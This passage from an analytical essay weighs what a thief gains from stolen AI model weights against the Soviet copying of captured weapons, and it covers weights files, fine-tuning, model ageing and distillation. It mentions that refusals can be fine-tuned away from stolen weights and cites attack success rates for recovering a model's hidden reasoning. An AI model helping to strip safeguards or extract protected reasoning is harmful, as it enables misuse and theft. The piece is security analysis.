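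There is disagreement about how much running costs reduce the value of a theft. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher and one of the study's co-authors, called them negligible in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and put the cost of running a language model at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, a token being a short piece of text. These figures are from the GPT-4 era, but the ratio between them is still informative. At half a cent per 1,000 tokens, a thief could produce 15.6 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each before the running costs equalled the training costs he avoided.

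Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this ratio could change greatly, because models that reason at length before answering use much more computing for each answer. He considers a case in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing per answer grows a hundredfold. The thief would then still have to pay for most of what makes the model good. In the example, the break-even point falls from 15.6 billion answers to 156 million, which a service giving ten million answers a day would reach in about sixteen days.

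Ord's conclusion depends on where the extra computing goes. He also considers the case where developers spend it during training, for example by having a slow, careful model produce material from which the next model learns. The developer has then already paid for the careful reasoning, and a thief gets the benefit in the weights. Companies probably spend extra computing both on training and on running their models, in proportions outsiders can't see. So running costs protect best against a rival who wants to offer the stolen model to the public, and hardly at all against a spy agency with a few servers.

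Banerjee reaches the same conclusion about public services for simpler reasons. A state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and a company that discovered the theft could release its own best model and win the customers back.

### What the file shows

An engineer who opens a weights file finds a long list of tables of numbers, called tensors, with their sizes and often descriptive names. The sizes alone reveal much about the model's design. If the first table has 200,000 rows and 8,192 columns, the model probably has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and represents each one as 8,192 numbers. If the same group of tables repeats sixty times, the model has sixty layers. Many parallel sets of tables suggest a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

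Other details can't be worked out from the sizes of the tables. Models relate words to each other with parallel units called attention heads, and a table of 8,192 by 8,192 looks the same whether 64 heads share it or 128. The file also may not record the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to numbers between one table and the next. A thief would have to try the likely options and see which one produces sensible text. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant expects that trying the standard activation functions would not take long if the model uses the same one throughout.

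Another participant is less sure. He guesses that rebuilding a secret model from only a list of named tables would take anywhere from many months to millions of years of one person's work, depending on how many new ideas its designers used. He notes that getting Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from. A range that wide mostly means that nobody knows how long the work would take. This matters less if a thief who can reach the weights can also reach at least some of the company's code, as he and others in the discussion expect. Nevo regards the missing architecture details as small compared with the cost of producing the weights.

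The thief can also study how the model behaves without the developer monitoring him or closing his account. He can read the model's full reasoning, which companies often hide from their customers, and see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Soviet engineers lost a K-13 each time they fired one to learn how it flew, but a thief can run the same test on stolen weights a million times.

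### What the file hides

A thief cannot see how the developer produced the weights. Banerjee writes that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", so a thief would learn little about how to do AI research. He describes his post as hastily written and does not discuss captured weapons, but his claim fits the distinction Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw between weights and ideas. Their examples of ideas include new ways of cleaning or choosing training data and better training algorithms. They point out that a subtle training trick may leave no sign that an outsider could detect.

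Stolen weights are most like the engine. Soviet metallurgists could analyse its turbine blades without learning how the British had made them. Similarly, a thief can read the exact value of each of the 1.05 trillion parameters without learning which data the developer used, in what order, or which earlier experiments failed.

The training data are hidden in a slightly different way, more like the Sidewinder's propellant, which had burned away before Soviet engineers could analyse it. The weights file likewise contains the effect of the data but not the data themselves, though some traces remain. Models can often reproduce passages that appeared many times in training, and a reader of Banerjee's post thought a thief might work out part of the training data from the weights. Banerjee mentions techniques for recovering such information, but expects little from them.

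Stolen weights differ from the engine in when the missing knowledge is needed. Soviet factories needed the metallurgy at once, because every new engine needed new blades and the old ones wore out. A thief of weights can simply copy the model, and needs the training recipe only to make a better one, so he can put off the problem that held up the Soviet metallurgists.

Banerjee allows for one exception. If a company trains a model on its own internal documents, or keeps training it while staff use it, some of the company's secrets may end up in the weights, and a thief could extract them by asking questions. It would be as if the Sidewinder had carried some of its own factory drawings. The reader who commented on the post doubted that companies put such material into their training data. That is probably right for models they sell, because customers could extract the secrets too. It is less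 clearly right for an assistant that only the company's own researchers use, because it would be more helpful if it were trained on the company's code and methods. Even then, a model's answers mix memorized facts with invented ones, so the thief would have to test them, though that takes far less time than discovering the secrets from scratch.

Anyone who wants the training recipe has to go after people and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, who rated spying through people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. According to RAND's study, some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to overhear on the phone. An alleged case arose in the autumn. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against an OpenAI employee for intercepting, or trying to intercept,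 spoken conversations. A charge is not proof, and his purpose is unclear, but a hidden microphone can pick up a training method, though not a terabyte of weights.

### Changing the model

Improving a captured machine was slow. OKB-134 needed about two years to lengthen the K-13's steering time. Tupolev was ordered to copy the B-29 without changes, and his later enlarged versions of the copy, the Tu-4, did not go into production. Soviet engineers had the most success with the Nene engine, which they developed into the more powerful VK-1. The VK-1 powered the MiG-17, the type of fighter that carried the unexploded Sidewinder home.

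Weights are much easier to change, through a short further round of training called fine-tuning. RAND's study describes methods applied after the main training as typically cheap. Some of them need only a small number of new parameters. They leave a large table of weights unchanged and train a correction to it, made by multiplying two thin tables. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million parameters, while two tables of 8,192 by 16 have about 262,000 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. The thief needs enough hardware to run the model and somewhat more to train the correction, but far less than the developer used.

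Of the changes a thief could make to a model, security researchers worry most about the removal of safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. Nevo says that anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and that the company cannot monitor a thief who runs the model on his own computers. None of the three machines had comparable safeguards. Nothing in the Sidewinder, for example, prevented it from being fired at American aircraft.

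Fine-tuning can make a model more useful for a particular job or bring out abilities it already has, but it is much less likely to turn an old model into a next-generation one. A thief who wants a next-generation model needs the data, the chips and the training recipe. The K-13 family had a similar limit. Soviet engineers gave it better seekers and fins until the mid-1970s, but the R-60 and R-73 that replaced it were new designs.

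Weights also don't wear out or get used up. An R-3S could be fired only once, and a turbine blade wore out after a limited number of hours. A thief can run the same weights in many places at once, and can sell them to a friendly government and still keep them. Banerjee thinks other states might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, although he doubts it would be worth that much if free models are only a few months behind.

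### Putting the model to work on research

A stolen model might be able to help design its successor, whereas a captured Sidewinder could help its captors design the next missile only as something to study. Banerjee gives the example of a model that its developer uses internally before release, making the company's AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way, which he sees as one of the better reasons to steal weights.

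On his figures, four months with such a model would produce twenty months' worth of research, a gain of sixteen months. That is an upper estimate. Much AI research consists of training trial models, which requires chips, so a country short of chips would have to wait to test good ideas. It would also need researchers who could tell the model what to work on and judge its results. The factor of five is also an assumption about a future model.

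Even a smaller gain would weaken the parallel with the engine. The recipe is hidden in the file, but a model that is good at research could help the thief rediscover it by proposing methods and writing programs to test them. Soviet metallurgists got no such help from the Nene. What a thief learns would then depend on both what an engineer can see inside the stolen model and how good the model is at research.

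A thief can also have the model produce as many worked answers as he likes, with full reasoning, and train his next model on them. This partly answers Banerjee's point that a thief learns little from the weights. He would still not know how the developer built the model, but he would have an excellent source of training data.

### How quickly weights age

The K-13 family was still in use decades after the capture. The engine also lasted well. In 1958, MiG-17s were fighting over the Taiwan Strait with an engine developed from the Nene, which the Soviet Union had bought eleven years earlier. The bomber, the Tu-4, aged fastest. It became fully operational in mid-1949, and by March 1955 Soviet engineers were using one as a flying target.

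A frontier model ages much faster than the missile, the bomber or the engine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. If that holds, a thief who steals a newly released model has an advantage for about four months, until a free model is roughly as good. If he steals the model before its release, the advantage also includes the time until the release.

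The money a thief saves also shrinks over time. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year as methods and chips improve. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $63 million to match after four months, $25 million after a year and about $6 million after two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a similar idea to stolen methods, which lose their value when something better replaces them or when a rival thinks of them independently.

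However, new models don't always make old ones useless. In early December 2026, three months after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, Zvi's newsletter *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. He judged it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. A stolen model might therefore stay useful for longer than its release date suggests.

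How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what the thief wants. When Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models soon makes a stolen one worthless, Nevo partly agreed for competition between countries, but thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. For misuse he thought ageing hardly mattered, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one. The R-3S was likewise outdated by the 1970s but still dangerous to an aircraft in front of it.

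### Copying from the outside

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing anything from the company's servers. In distillation, developers send a stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and train their own model, the student, to give similar answers. The student has its own architecture and weights. It is a functional substitute for the whole model, whereas the K-13 had substitutes for only some of the Sidewinder's parts. The closest parallel in the missile's history is the front fins of the R-13M1, because a good photograph would have shown their shape.

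Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, partly through resellers that hid where the requests came from, and that this greatly shortened development and cut its cost. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

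Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects such claims. Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 only that August. The agencies may have meant later versions that DeepSeek published under the same names. The mistake doesn't refute the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the list of models.

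It is harder to establish how much distillation helped Chinese developers than whether they used it. A joint congressional report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. Both accounts can be true, because a student model learns well only if its developer already has a good model to start from, enough chips, and engineers who know how to use the teacher model's answers. Soviet industry similarly needed its experience with the K-5 and K-8 missiles to make much use of a captured Sidewinder.

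Distillation gives a rival less than theft does. The student model only approximates the teacher model, and its developers normally see the teacher's final answers but not the reasoning behind them. That reasoning is especially valuable for training because it contains steps that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes efforts to protect it. In the company's own tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent testers might get different numbers. The defence covers only the hidden reasoning, and Tom's Hardware notes that foreign developers also buy records of other people's ordinary conversations with the models, which are hard to keep off the market.

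A rival also can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use, so anyone who wants an unreleased model has to steal it. If the American agencies are even partly right, distillation is probably one reason open models stay so close to the frontier. A company that blocked distillation would slow its imitators, and the gap of about four months would grow. But a stolen model would then stay ahead of the free ones for longer, so the weights would be more worth stealing.
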